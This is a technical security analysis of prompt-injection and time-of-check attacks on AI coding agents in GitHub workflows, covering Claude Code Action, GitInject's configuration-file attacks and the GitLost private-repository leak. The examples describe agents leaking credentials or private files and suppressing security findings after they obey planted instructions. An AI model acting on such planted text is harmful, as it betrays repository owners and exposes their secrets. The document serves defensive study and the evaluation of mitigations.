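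A fixed list of answers limits what a model's reply can do, but the reply can still be wrong. In GitHub Next's Canary, models that have no tools check incoming text before a more powerful agent reads it. Each model may answer only "harmful" or "harmless", and if the answers are malformed or inconclusive, the code blocks the text. In a test on 590 inputs, the best inexpensive set of three models still passed 4 of the 295 harmful ones, which would then reach the more powerful agent.

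A labeller's errors usually matter much less. With the safeguards above, an attacker can cause the wrong label to be applied only to issues they opened. Someone who wants a particular label can often get it anyway by making up a problem that fits. A wrong label may waste some of the maintainers' time or put the issue in the wrong queue, and the model's ordinary errors have the same effects.

The exception is a label that grants approval or starts other software. Some projects let an agent run only after a maintainer has applied an approval label. The repository of Streamlit, a tool for building data apps, has a workflow that starts an agent when an issue is labelled, and Fendley and colleagues also extracted credentials from a copy of that workflow. Such labels should therefore be left off the list the labeller can choose from.

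## Claude Code Action: holding inputs to the moment of the trigger

Projects use approval labels so that a maintainer reads a stranger's text before an agent acts on it. But the agent usually reads the text later than the maintainer did, and it can change in between. For example:

- **10:00** A maintainer reads an issue, finds it harmless and starts the agent.
- **10:01** A stranger edits one of their own comments on the issue.
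- **10:02** The workflow fetches the comments and builds the prompt.

The prompt now contains text that no maintainer has read. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem, because something changes between the check and the use. Fendley and colleagues note that an outsider can edit a comment, update the proposed code, or replace something that the issue refers to.

The agent in this example may be perfectly closed. The condition R(e) ⊆ P(e) concerns which items the agent reads, and the edited comment is the same item at 10:00 and at 10:02. To keep the edit out, the prefetch must also fix the version of each item. A *snapshot* is the exact version of each input as it stood when the event occurred. If x(t) is the text of item x at time t, and the event occurs at time t₀, the snapshot is

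S(e) = {x(t₀) : x ∈ P(e)}.

A workflow that queries GitHub after the trigger gets each item as it is at the time of the query, including any changes people have made since the trigger.

### How the action gathers its material

Claude Code Action is Anthropic's add-on for running its coding agent, Claude Code, in GitHub workflows. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a developer can mention @claude in a comment to have the agent analyse code, change it and push the changes to the repository. The add-on's guide, *Security*, says that by default only people with write access can start the agent. A stranger's text therefore normally reaches the agent when a maintainer runs it on the stranger's issue or pull request.

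The action fetches most of the initial material before the model starts. In the August 2025 code changes by Bhat and murali (2025), it queries GitHub for the issue or pull request and its comments, plus the reviews and list of changed files for a pull request, and then builds the prompt. The prompt instructs the model to take its instructions from the comment that triggered the run, and to ignore requests in other comments unless the triggering comment says otherwise. If a label started the run, there is no triggering comment, so the model takes its task from the issue body.

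Before these changes, the action used whatever comments the query returned. On 29 August 2025 Bhat added a time filter. According to the commit message in Bhat and murali, its purpose was to stop people from "editing existing comments after Claude is triggered". The filter works in four steps:

1. Take the time of the triggering comment or review from the event payload.
2. Fetch the other comments and reviews, with the times when people wrote and last edited them.
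3. Drop everything written after the trigger.
4. Drop everything last edited after the trigger, even if it is years old.

Any comment that passes the filter has the same text at t₁ as it had at t₀, so it belongs to the snapshot. Some of the snapshot's comments may be missing, because the filter drops an edited comment instead of restoring the earlier version.

The filter initially had a trigger time only for comments and reviews, so for other events, such as a new label, it let every comment through. It also didn't apply to the issue's body, which still came from the query. The unfiltered body mattered most when a label started the run, because it then contained the agent's task. A stranger who had opened the issue could have rewritten that task after the maintainer approved it.

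Anthropic began taking the title from the event payload in January 2026, with pull request 793, and the body in February, with pull request 904. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.45*, a copy of the release notes, lists the change to the body as a hardening measure against time-of-check to time-of-use attacks. Using the payload is simpler than filtering by time, since a later edit on GitHub can't alter data that GitHub has already sent. It also preserves the original text, which a filter would have to discard.

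The same method doesn't work for earlier comments. When someone posts a comment, the payload contains that comment but not the rest of the discussion, so the action still has to query for the others and filter them.

### A label event that moved the cutoff

The time filter depends on an accurate trigger time. A comment's payload includes the time it was posted, but for a label the action looked up the time in the issue's history. Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* cites pull request 1592, which derives trigger times for issue and pull request events.

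In August 2026 the security company CodeAnt AI reported a flaw in this lookup. Jha explains in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that version 1.0.185 of the action made two separate decisions when someone applied the label that starts the agent. It first checked whether the person named in the event payload had write access. It then searched the issue's current history for every time anyone had applied the same label, and used the most recent time as the cutoff for comments. It didn't check that this labeling was the event that had started the run.

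An attacker needed GitHub's triage role, which lets a collaborator comment and manage labels but not change code. CodeAnt's test followed this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:59 | The issue already contains a task written by a maintainer |
| 10:01 | The maintainer applies the "claude" label, which authorises the run |
| 10:02 | A triage collaborator posts a comment containing a false approval value |
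| 10:03 | The collaborator removes the label and applies it again |

The correct cutoff is 10:01, which excludes the comment. But the action set t₀ to 10:03, the time of the newest labelling in the history, so the filter included the comment even though it worked as designed.

The action rejected the collaborator's own label event, so the collaborator couldn't start the agent directly. But the flaw let them add material to a run that a maintainer had authorised, and in that run the agent could edit files, then commit and push the changes.

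CodeAnt tested the flaw in two parts. The first ran the action's own code on prepared replies from GitHub. The comment entered the prompt only when the history contained a later event with the same label, not a different one. The second part used a local repository, fake credentials and a local stand-in for the model service. The maintainer's task was to copy the latest approval value into a file, commit it and push it. The pushed file contained the attacker's value whenever the cutoff moved, and the run created no file when it didn't. Both parts gave the same results three times in a row.

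The false comment contained no instructions, so training models to ignore planted commands doesn't solve this problem. A model that resists every prompt injection could still copy the value, because the maintainer had asked it to.

The tests don't measure how often an attacker would succeed on GitHub itself. The second labelling has to happen after the maintainer's event but before the action looks up the history, which is easier if the job is waiting in a queue. The attacker also needs the triage role on the project, so the flaw is much harder to exploit than the one in Cline's workflow, which anyone could start by opening an issue.

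CodeAnt reported the flaw to Anthropic on 5 August. Anthropic confirmed it on 13 August, rated its severity High (7.5 out of 10), and awarded a bounty the next day. As of 24 August, no version was confirmed to fix it.

Jha recommends using one event's identity throughout the run, from checking permissions to gathering comments. If the action must search the history, it should at least check that the same person applied the label, and stop if more than one event could match. Checking the person isn't enough on its own, since a maintainer may remove a label and reapply it for an innocent reason.

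### Events that don't identify the code

The most important input for a pull request is often the code. Git, the version-control system that GitHub uses, gives each commit (a saved version of the project) an identifier computed from its contents. Changing any file produces a different identifier, so one identifier fixes the version of every file in the project.

When a developer opens or updates a pull request, the event payload includes the commit identifier, usually called a SHA. When somebody comments on a pull request, the payload contains the pull request's number but not the identifier of its latest commit, as adnanthekhan points out in *Who's SHA is it Anyway*. A workflow that needs the code must then look up the current commit on GitHub, and that commit may be newer than the comment.

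| Event | In the payload | What the workflow still has to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens an issue | Title, body | Nothing, if the task concerns only the issue's text |
| Someone labels an issue | Title, body, label | Comments |
| Someone comments on an issue | Title, body, new comment | Earlier comments |
| Someone comments on a pull request | Title, body, new comment, number | Earlier comments, commit identifier, code |
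| Someone opens or updates a pull request | Title, body, commit identifier | Comments, code for that commit |

The code in the last row is safe to fetch late, because the identifier determines exactly what the workflow gets. The list of changed files, in the row above, has no identifier from the moment of the trigger. Claude Code Action's August 2025 filter covered comments and reviews but not this list.

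adnanthekhan found the same problem in Google Cloud Build, a service for building and testing software. When an outsider proposed a change, Cloud Build waited for a maintainer to approve the build with a comment, then fetched the latest commit. In a test, adnanthekhan opened a harmless pull request and had a script replace the code as soon as the approval appeared. Cloud Build ran the replacement, which no maintainer had reviewed. The script had to check for the approval at least five times a second. GitHub's own workflows give an attacker more time, because their jobs take a few seconds to start.

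adnanthekhan reported this in November 2024, and Google paid a bounty of $30,000 and marked the problem as fixed in June 2025. Cloud Build now runs the newest commit that its own servers first saw at least five seconds earlier. If there is a recent commit that it hasn't checked, it asks the maintainer to specify the full identifier of the commit to build.

Asking for the identifier also prevents a mistake that a snapshot can't. Suppose a maintainer reads the code at 9:55, the outsider changes it at 9:58, and the maintainer approves it at 10:00 without reloading the page. A perfect snapshot from 10:00 would contain code the maintainer never read. With the full identifier, the approval refers to one version instead of whatever is current when the comment arrives.

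adnanthekhan tried to get around the fix in two ways, and neither worked. One was to backdate a commit, since Git lets its author choose the date. The other was to push new code in the same second as the approval, because GitHub gives the time of a comment event only to the second. The second attempt also points to a weakness in simple time filters. The August 2025 version of Anthropic's filter kept any comment whose last edit had the same timestamp as the trigger, so it wouldn't have caught an edit made later within that second.

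### The cost of a snapshot

A snapshot also excludes honest corrections. Suppose someone reports that a program crashes in version 4.2, and a maintainer starts the agent at 10:00. At 10:01 the reporter corrects the version to 4.3. If the mistake was in the issue's body, the agent receives the original text and may spend its run on the wrong version. If it was in a comment, Claude Code Action drops the whole comment, along with any crash log or other useful details, because its filter removes comments edited after the trigger, even if the edit only fixes a spelling mistake.

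Nothing in the prompt then shows the agent that a comment is missing, and the maintainer may not know either. The August 2025 code printed dropped comments to the job's log, but people seldom read the log of a job that seems to have worked.

A recheck like the one in the database system Calvin could help. Before the agent pushes its changes, ordinary code would compare the current issue with the snapshot. If they differed, the code could show the maintainer which comments had changed and provide an option to start a new run. The changed text would stay out of the prompt until the maintainer had read it. Restarting automatically would be worse, because it would let in unreviewed text, and a stranger could keep the agent busy by repeatedly editing a comment.

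For short runs on quiet issues, keeping out unreviewed text is probably worth missing a late correction. The loss is greater in a busy discussion, or when a job waits a long time in a queue, because more people will have added or corrected something by the time the agent starts.

### What the agent can still reach

Fixing the prefetched text doesn't stop Claude Code from reading other things during the run. It can open files in the repository, including configuration files that the workflow's author never listed as inputs, and its tools may let it read the issue again. *Security* gives an example of a restricted set of tools that allows only GitHub's command for viewing an issue. That command returns the current version, so an agent that uses it can read an edit that the snapshot excluded. To exclude such edits, the agent's tools would also have to return the saved versions.

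A snapshot also keeps any hostile text that was there before the trigger. Claude Code Action removes several kinds of hidden text, such as comments that GitHub doesn't display, but Anthropic warns that people may find new ways to hide instructions. On public repositories, a project can list the accounts whose comments the action may pass to the model.

In June 2026 Microsoft published an analysis of what such text could make the agent do. Claude Code's tool for running commands could use a sandbox that blocked access to the workflow's secrets, but its tool for reading files ran outside that sandbox, in the agent's process, and could read the process's settings. These included the key for Anthropic's service and could include other credentials.

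Microsoft tested this in a lab workflow that people without write access could start. Allowing them to start it turns on the extra protection for commands. Hostile text disguised as a routine compliance task led the model to read the key and output it in a form that GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets didn't recognise. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. On 5 May Anthropic released a fix in Claude Code 2.1.128, which makes the file-reading tool refuse to read a number of sensitive system files. The fix is narrower than running the tool inside the sandbox, because it protects only the listed files.

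A snapshot is also little help if an attacker can start the run, since the attacker then chooses both the text and when the snapshot is taken. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action*, a researcher found that anyone could get past the action's permission check by registering a bot account. The bot could open an issue that looked like an error message but contained instructions for the agent. If the agent followed them, it could expose credentials that gave the attacker write access to the repository. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days of the report.

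Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which says an agent should do no more than two of three things: take in untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things outside itself. An agent that reads strangers' issues and pushes commits already does the first and third. To follow the rule, it would have to run without access to any secrets, including the key it uses to call the model.

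## Configuration files in pull requests: inputs nobody listed

A snapshot fixes the version of every item on the workflow author's list, but the agent program may also load files that aren't on the list. Most coding agents look for a file of standing instructions in the project and add it to the context before the model starts work. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, OpenAI's Codex for AGENTS.md, and Google's Gemini CLI for GEMINI.md. Developers use these files to record how to build and test the project, or which conventions to follow. These files are ambient inputs, and when an agent reviews a stranger's pull request, the stranger may have written them.

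Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found in *GitInject* that instructions in a pull request's configuration files often worked on models that ignored the same instructions in its description.

### What the software loads by itself

Claude Code and Codex can each load several instruction files. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md from the folder where it starts and from every folder above it. It loads those in subfolders only when the model reads a file there. A CLAUDE.md file can also import other files, which can import more, up to four steps deep, so a single ambient input can begin a reference chain. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex goes from the project's top folder down to the working folder and loads at most one instruction file from each folder along the way.

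Some agents read configuration files meant for competing agents. The Copilot coding agent reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md as well as GitHub's own formats, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025).

The list can also grow when the software updates. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic added support to Claude Code for AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. If a workflow deletes CLAUDE.md from outsiders' pull requests as a precaution but leaves AGENTS.md in place, the deletion can now cause Claude Code to read AGENTS.md.

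The *checkout* step copies a project's files onto the machine running the workflow. For a pull request, GitHub's standard checkout produces the project as it would look with the proposed change merged. If an outsider's pull request adds or edits CLAUDE.md, their version is therefore in the working folder when Claude Code starts, even though no maintainer has accepted it.

Let A(e) be the ambient inputs for event e. The agent can be closed only if A(e) ⊆ P(e). A closed agent may read its fixed instructions, and the maintainers' own CLAUDE.md could reasonably count as part of them. The version in a pull request can't, because it changes with the event and a stranger may have written it.

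### Two levels of trust

Agent programs present some text to the model with more authority than other text. Isbarov and colleagues distinguish *operator-level* instructions, which come from whoever runs the agent, from *user-level* content, such as a pull request's description pasted into the prompt. Agent programs present configuration files at the operator level. Claude Code Action, for example, told the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md.

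This authority makes the files useful, since a project's conventions would have little effect if the agent could disregard them. But once the program has loaded an outsider's file with that authority, the model can't distinguish it from one the owner wrote, so training models to distrust pull request descriptions doesn't help.

In an interactive session, Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it runs certain project settings. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes Anthropic's view that this decision also covers "content subsequently checked out into it, including other branches", so the trust still applies when the folder's contents change. The non-interactive mode, which is meant for scripts, doesn't ask. Anthropic explains that, by default, this mode runs the project's hooks (commands that run at certain points in a session) and connects to the project's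 tool servers even if nobody has ever trusted the folder.

An older version of this problem doesn't involve AI. GitHub warns against workflows that check out an outsider's code in a privileged job and then run the project's scripts, because the outsider may have changed those scripts. The usual precaution is to start the workflow with GitHub's `pull_request` event, which withholds repository secrets from outsiders' pull requests, instead of `pull_request_target`, which provides them. This helps less when the workflow runs an agent, because the agent already has some privileges and an outsider can steer it with ordinary sentences.

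### The same instruction in two places

GitInject runs its attacks on GitHub itself. For each run, it creates a temporary repository with a working agent workflow, opens the hostile pull request or issue, waits for the workflow to finish, checks the result and deletes the repository. Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each combination of attack, workflow and model five times. On GitHub, the attack in each combination succeeded either all five times or never.

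Two kinds of attack allow a direct comparison between the pull request's text and a configuration file. One tries to make the agent find a credential on the machine and publish it in a review comment, and the other tries to make it overlook a security flaw. In the test of the second attack, the pull request added a module that was supposed to protect a website against forged requests but compared secret tokens unsafely. Claude reported the flaw when no hostile file was present, but commented only on unrelated matters when a CLAUDE.md file claimed that a separate team reviewed such code.

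Nine models received both attacks by both routes:

| Models | Publishing a credential | Overlooking a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | File only | File only |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | File only | File and text |
| GPT-4o mini | File and text | File and text |
| Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 | Neither | Neither |

Seven models followed the configuration file in both attacks, which gives fourteen comparisons between the file and the text. In ten of them only the file succeeded, and in the other four both did.

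Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 were the newest models tested from their companies, so the weakness may be disappearing as models improve. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the study, complied with both files. These results also don't show how newer models would behave, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared in September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, which appeared in November.

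The exact wording made little difference. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each attack for each route and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty written for the file worked, and none of the twenty written for the description did.

The researchers also built similar Claude workflows for GitLab, another site for hosting code, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Both configuration-file attacks worked in all five runs on each site. On Hugging Face, the description alone also made the agent reveal a credential every time and overlook the flaw once in five runs. The researchers suspect the agent gave the description the same authority as a configuration file, but they didn't check.

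The Gemini tests used a riskier setting than Google's example. The researchers switched the event to `pull_request_target`, which Google documents with a security warning, because the workflow would otherwise have had no secret key to steal.

The results for Claude may depend on the version of Claude Code Action. OSV's *CVE 2026 47751*, an entry in a database of software flaws, describes a related problem with .mcp.json, a file that lists extra tool servers for the agent to start. Before version 1.0.74, the action started any server listed in an outsider's copy of the file, so an attacker could run code on the machine without having to influence the model. Anthropic's fix restores that file and the .claude folder from the *base branch*, the version of the project that the pull request would change.

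By April 2026 the action restored eight paths in this way, including the top-level CLAUDE.md. But mahangu (2026) pointed out in *fix*, a proposed change to the action's code, that it still missed CLAUDE.md files in subfolders. A version that restores the top-level file should stop an attack that relies on that file, but not one that uses a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder.

### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five legitimate review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

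| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't store GitHub's access token in the checkout | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Strip .md files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Review only listed authors' pull requests | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
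| Token, tool and .md measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Full stack: those three plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Keeping the access token out of the checkout is the easiest recommendation to accept, because it takes one line in the workflow and blocked no legitimate work. Restricting tools stopped the credential thefts, but it can't make a reviewer notice a flaw, since an agent can leave something out of its review without using any tools.

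Stripping .md files is one way to close the inputs. Before the model starts, ordinary code deletes the files that the agent program would otherwise load, which shrinks A(e). This stopped all six configuration-file attacks, including the three that suppressed findings. The three remaining attacks used the pull request's description, which the workflow includes in the prompt by design.

Withholding .md files also removes a project's ordinary documentation, so the agent can't review changes to the manual or notice that the manual no longer matches the code. One of the five legitimate tasks involved such a mismatch, and it is probably the one that failed under this defence. The agent also loses the maintainers' own instructions unless the workflow restores them from the base branch.

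Stripping one type of file may also leave other routes open. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these routes, but they note that the number of such mechanisms grew during their study. A project that maintains a list of files to delete has to update it whenever a provider changes which files its software loads.

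The author filter stopped all nine attacks only because they came from people outside the trusted list, whose work it refuses to review. It is therefore no help to a project that wants automated review of strangers' contributions. The filter also doesn't protect against a hostile configuration file that somebody merged earlier.

One of the two attacks that survived the three cheaper measures was designed only to run up the owner's bill. The attacker fills the pull request description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a very long answer. This cost the owner about $1.11 per pull request when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. Limiting input length would reduce this cost but also reject some large legitimate changes.

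### How much the tests can prove

Five runs are few. If an attack fails n times out of n, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval that the researchers use (the Wilson interval) is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

For n = 5 this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4 per cent, so an attack that failed in all five runs might still have a true success rate that high. One that worked in all five might have a true success rate as low as 56.6 per cent. To bring the upper limit below 5 per cent, the researchers would have needed 73 failures in a row for each combination. The difference between file and text is better supported than any single result, because it recurs across models from three companies.

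A failure also means only that one particular attack didn't work. Isbarov and colleagues don't claim to have tried every route. They reported their findings to the companies before publication, so some results may have changed since.

Tests on live systems found attacks that simulations missed. A simulated benchmark answers the agent's tool calls with prepared results instead of running them on a real machine. The researchers adapted their attacks to three of these benchmarks, InjecAgent, ToolEmu and AgentDojo, the last of which is widely used for prompt injection. They then compared the simulated and live results for 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of the combinations worked on GitHub. AgentDojo missed ten of them, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all fourteen.

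Those miss rates depend heavily on the choice of attacks and may not apply to other kinds. Six of the ten attacks needed something that exists only on a real GitHub machine, such as a stored credential or the special status of CLAUDE.md. The simulated tools returned nothing useful for these six, so they were bound to fail in simulation. The comparison does show that these simulators leave out important ambient inputs.

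Simulations can also report dangers that don't exist. In one planned attack, hostile text in an error log led Claude to replace a published release with unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started because GitHub leaves out data that the workflow checks for. The researchers dropped the attack, but they expect a simulator would have reported it as a serious vulnerability.

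### Building up from an empty folder

The designer of a closed-world agent has to list what the software loads as well as what the workflow passes to it. Deleting the dangerous files from a full checkout requires a complete list of everything the program might read, including whatever the next update adds. It is safer to start with an empty folder and add only what the task needs, because forgetting a file then only makes the review worse, whereas a file missed during deletion can let a stranger give the agent instructions.

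For a reviewing agent, this could work as follows:

1. Start on a fresh machine in an empty folder, with no instruction files in the folders above it or in the user's home folder.
2. Turn off automatic loading.
3. Copy in the code the reviewer needs from the base branch, and pass the maintainers' instructions explicitly.
4. Put the proposed change in the prompt as text that shows which lines it adds and removes.

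A hostile CLAUDE.md then reaches the model as part of the change under review, without operator-level authority. The model can still review legitimate edits to the documentation, which stripping would have hidden. Hostile text may still influence the model, as the description did in four of the fourteen comparisons, but an attacker can no longer give that text operator-level authority, which was more effective.

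Anthropic offers a "bare mode" for the second step, which skips CLAUDE.md, hooks, plugins and project tool servers unless the person running it passes them in. Anthropic recommends it for scripts and plans to make it the default for non-interactive runs. In bare mode, the model can still run commands and read and edit files, so the agent isn't closed unless the workflow also removes those tools.

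If the agent needs the outsider's complete files, for example to run tests, *Security* recommends a compromise in which the base branch stays in the main folder, the pull request goes in a subfolder, and Claude Code gets access to that subfolder as an additional directory. By default, Claude Code doesn't load CLAUDE.md files from additional directories, but it does load them from subfolders of the working folder when the model reads files there. The pull request's folder is both, so a maintainer who relies on this arrangement should test which rule applies.

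Adding bare mode doesn't fully solve the problem, because it makes an exception for additional directories and loads any *skills* in their .claude/skills folders. Skills are packaged instructions for particular tasks, and in this arrangement the outsider could have written them.

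## GitHub Agentic Workflows: prefetch steps and the GitLost leak

GitHub Agentic Workflows is a product with a place for scripts that build up an agent's inputs from an empty folder. A developer writes a text file with settings at the top and plain English instructions below, and GitHub's compiler turns it into an ordinary workflow. GitHub released a technical preview in February 2026, a public preview in June and the finished product on 28 October, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

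In GitHub Agentic Workflows, scripts can prefetch material before the model starts, and the agent can also search GitHub during the run.

### Scripts, then the agent, then checked writes

GitHub calls the scripted arrangement *DeterministicOps*. It has three stages:

1. Ordinary code queries GitHub and saves the results as files in a folder that the agent can open.
2. The agent reads the files and requests changes, such as a comment or new release notes.
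3. Once the agent has finished, separate jobs check the requests and carry them out.

GitHub calls the third stage *safe outputs*. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the agent has only read permission, and that its tool for "posting" a comment merely records the request. After the run, code checks that the workflow's author allowed that kind of change and that the agent has not exceeded the author's limit, such as three pull requests per run. The code also removes secrets and other unwanted content, such as web addresses. According to GitHub's public preview announcement (2026), another job scans the proposed changes for threats before any take effect. OpenAI's issue labeller also separates the model from the job that makes changes, but with fewer checks.

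GitHub designed all this on the assumption that an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't". The agent therefore never holds the key for the model service. A separate program stores the key and adds it to the agent's requests, which avoids the weakness Microsoft found in Claude Code's file-reading tool.

GitHub is less strict about files. The agent can read the machine's whole file system, except for selected paths that GitHub covers with empty folders. GitHub chose this because coding work needs compilers, scripts and much else already on the machine. The drawback is that any path nobody thought to cover stays readable, and deleting configuration files from a checkout has the same problem.

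DeterministicOps doesn't close an agent's inputs, either. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, agents get read-only access to GitHub by default, so an agent can look up things that the scripts didn't fetch. A workflow author who wants closed inputs also has to remove that access.

### The release-notes example

GitHub's main example of DeterministicOps is the release-notes workflow with the limit of 100 merged pull requests. The agent gets the list of pull requests and the release's existing text, and a safe-output job adds the agent's summary above that text.

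Let m be the number of pull requests merged since the last release and L the limit. Even if the script always returned the most recently merged ones, it would miss max(0, m − L) of them and include max(0, L − m) from earlier releases. For releases of 130 and 12 changes, the limit of 100 compares with other queries as follows:

| Query | Release of 130 changes | Release of 12 changes |
|---|---|---|
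| Latest 100 | Misses 30 | Adds 88 from earlier releases |
| Latest 200 | Adds 70 from earlier releases | Adds 188 from earlier releases |
| Everything since the previous version | Exact | Exact |

Raising the limit avoids leaving out pull requests that belong to the release, but it adds unrelated ones that are hard for the agent to identify. The script saves only each pull request's number, title and labels. Without merge dates, the agent can't tell from the list which 12 of the 100 belong to this release, though the release's existing text may help if somebody has already listed the changes there.

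The real query is somewhat worse than the table suggests, because GitHub's command sorts pull requests by creation date. One opened a year ago and merged yesterday may not be among the 100, even if the release is small. The list also leaves out descriptions, and a title such as "Refactor session handling" isn't enough to show that every user will have to log in again.

A better query would work from the two versions themselves:

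1. Find the previous version by its number, not its date, because a project may publish version 4.2.1 after 5.0.
2. Use Git to list the commits that the new version contains and the previous one doesn't.
3. Ask GitHub which pull request each commit came from, and remove duplicates.
4. Save the title, description and labels of each pull request, plus the messages of any commits that didn't come from one.

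If C(v) is the set of commits in version v, the second step computes C(new) ∖ C(old), whose size varies from release to release. Listing everything merged since the last release date would be simpler, but it can give the wrong list when a project maintains several versions at once, because a change merged last week may be in version 5 and not in 4.2.1.

The better query still misses some of the context behind changes. When developers copy a fix from one branch to another, the copy gets a new identifier, and GitHub may not link it to the pull request that explained the fix. Three pull requests may together add one feature whose purpose is explained only in a planning discussion. Developers may also keep the description of a security fix vague until most users have updated. The agent can still write acceptable notes in these cases, but someone who knows the project should read them before publication.

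A prefetch can also return outdated data. Another of GitHub's examples caches the list of pull requests to avoid repeated queries. Each run restores the list from an earlier run, and the script fetches a new one only if it finds no saved list. The agent therefore keeps getting the first list until GitHub deletes the cache, even if developers have merged more changes since. Checking the list's age, or storing it under the name of the release, would fix this.

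### GitLost

In the release example, hostile text in a pull request's title might produce misleading release notes. An agent that can read private data and post in public can do more harm. On 6 July 2026, Levi, in *GitLost*, described such a case, which researchers at the company Noma Security had tested. The workflow had these properties:

- It started when somebody, or some other program, assigned an issue to a person.
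- It read the issue's title and body.
- It could read the organisation's other repositories, both public and private.
- It could post a public comment on the issue.

The researchers opened an issue in a public test repository. It looked like a routine request from a sales executive who had just met a customer, and it included a question about a file in a private repository. An automation then assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the README file (a project's introductory page) from both the public and private repositories and posted their contents in a public comment.

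GitHub's safeguards against this blocked some attempts, but Levi kept varying the text until a small change in phrasing led the model to comply. One success doesn't show how often the attack would work, though an attacker can also keep trying. The private repository was part of the test setup, so no company lost data.

GitHub says that, by default, only people with write access can start an agentic workflow. But the event in this test was the issue's assignment, which an automation performed. If the access check used the account behind the event, it would have applied to the automation rather than the stranger. Any project that automatically assigns new issues could have the same gap.

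Safe outputs had little basis for blocking the comment, because the workflow's author had allowed comments, the agent posted only one, and nothing in a README's text shows that it comes from a private repository. Code that checks the type, number and wording of an agent's updates can't identify private information unless it also has a record of where the information came from.

### The same workflow with closed inputs

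The hostile text arrived with the event, so a closed-world agent would have read it as well. Runtime retrieval came in only afterwards, when the model asked for the private file. A closed version of the workflow could run as follows:

1. Code copies the issue's title and body from the event payload.
2. Code adds the README of the same public repository.
3. A model with no tools for reading GitHub writes a reply.
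4. A safe-output job posts the reply as a comment.

P(e) is then {title, body, public README}. The attack succeeds or fails at each step as follows:

| Step of the attack | Original workflow | Closed version |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text reaches the model | Yes | Yes |
| The model tries to comply | Yes, after several attempts | Possibly |
| The agent reads the private README | Yes | No, because nothing can fetch it |
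| The agent posts a public comment | Yes | Yes, but without private data |

The stranger may still get the agent to post something false or embarrassing under the organisation's name. The model might make up the contents of a private README, which could cause some alarm until someone checked.

Limiting the agent's credentials to the one public repository would also break the attack at the third step, as prefetch does. Even with full runtime retrieval, the agent couldn't fetch the private file. GitLost therefore mainly supports keeping the read scope small. Closing the inputs limits what the model can reach to P(e), but a workflow author can get most of the same protection here by narrowing one access token.

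Prefetch also would not have helped if the private file had been in P(e), as in the example of the customer's account record and the public forum. A workflow author could easily make this mistake, for example by adding a private server's documentation to every prompt because many bug reports about a public app are really about the server. To prevent a leak, the author would have to leave the documentation out, or send the reply to a private channel and let a developer answer in public.

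Noma's advice includes sanitising users' text before it reaches the agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. That would do little against GitLost, because the issue contained only ordinary sentences. Noma also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, a database attack that programmers largely prevent by keeping users' data separate from commands. A reader objects in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) that an agent is supposed to treat what the user writes as a request. This objection is good for an agent that answers issues, but weaker for one that only labels them.

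### Who was at fault

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub knew Noma planned to publish, but didn't respond when the news site The Register asked for comment. Noma had accepted that no code change would fully fix the problem, and proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing access keys between repositories. GitHub hadn't added the note at the time of the report.

Some coverage blamed the workflow's settings, as in the title of Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). GitHub's documentation gives this view some support. According to GitHub's FAQ for the product, an agentic workflow can read other repositories only if its author supplies a personal access token that covers them. So somebody had to give the agent access to private code and also let it answer strangers in public. In its description of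 the product's architecture, GitHub lists misconfiguration and overly permissive settings among the causes of security failures.

Levi places more weight on the difference in access between the agent and the attacker. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi describes the agent as "a credentialed actor" with access to repositories that the attacker can't read. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, only to get the agent to use the access it already has. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, advises organisations with such agents to treat everything in their private repositories "as one well-crafted issue away from public".

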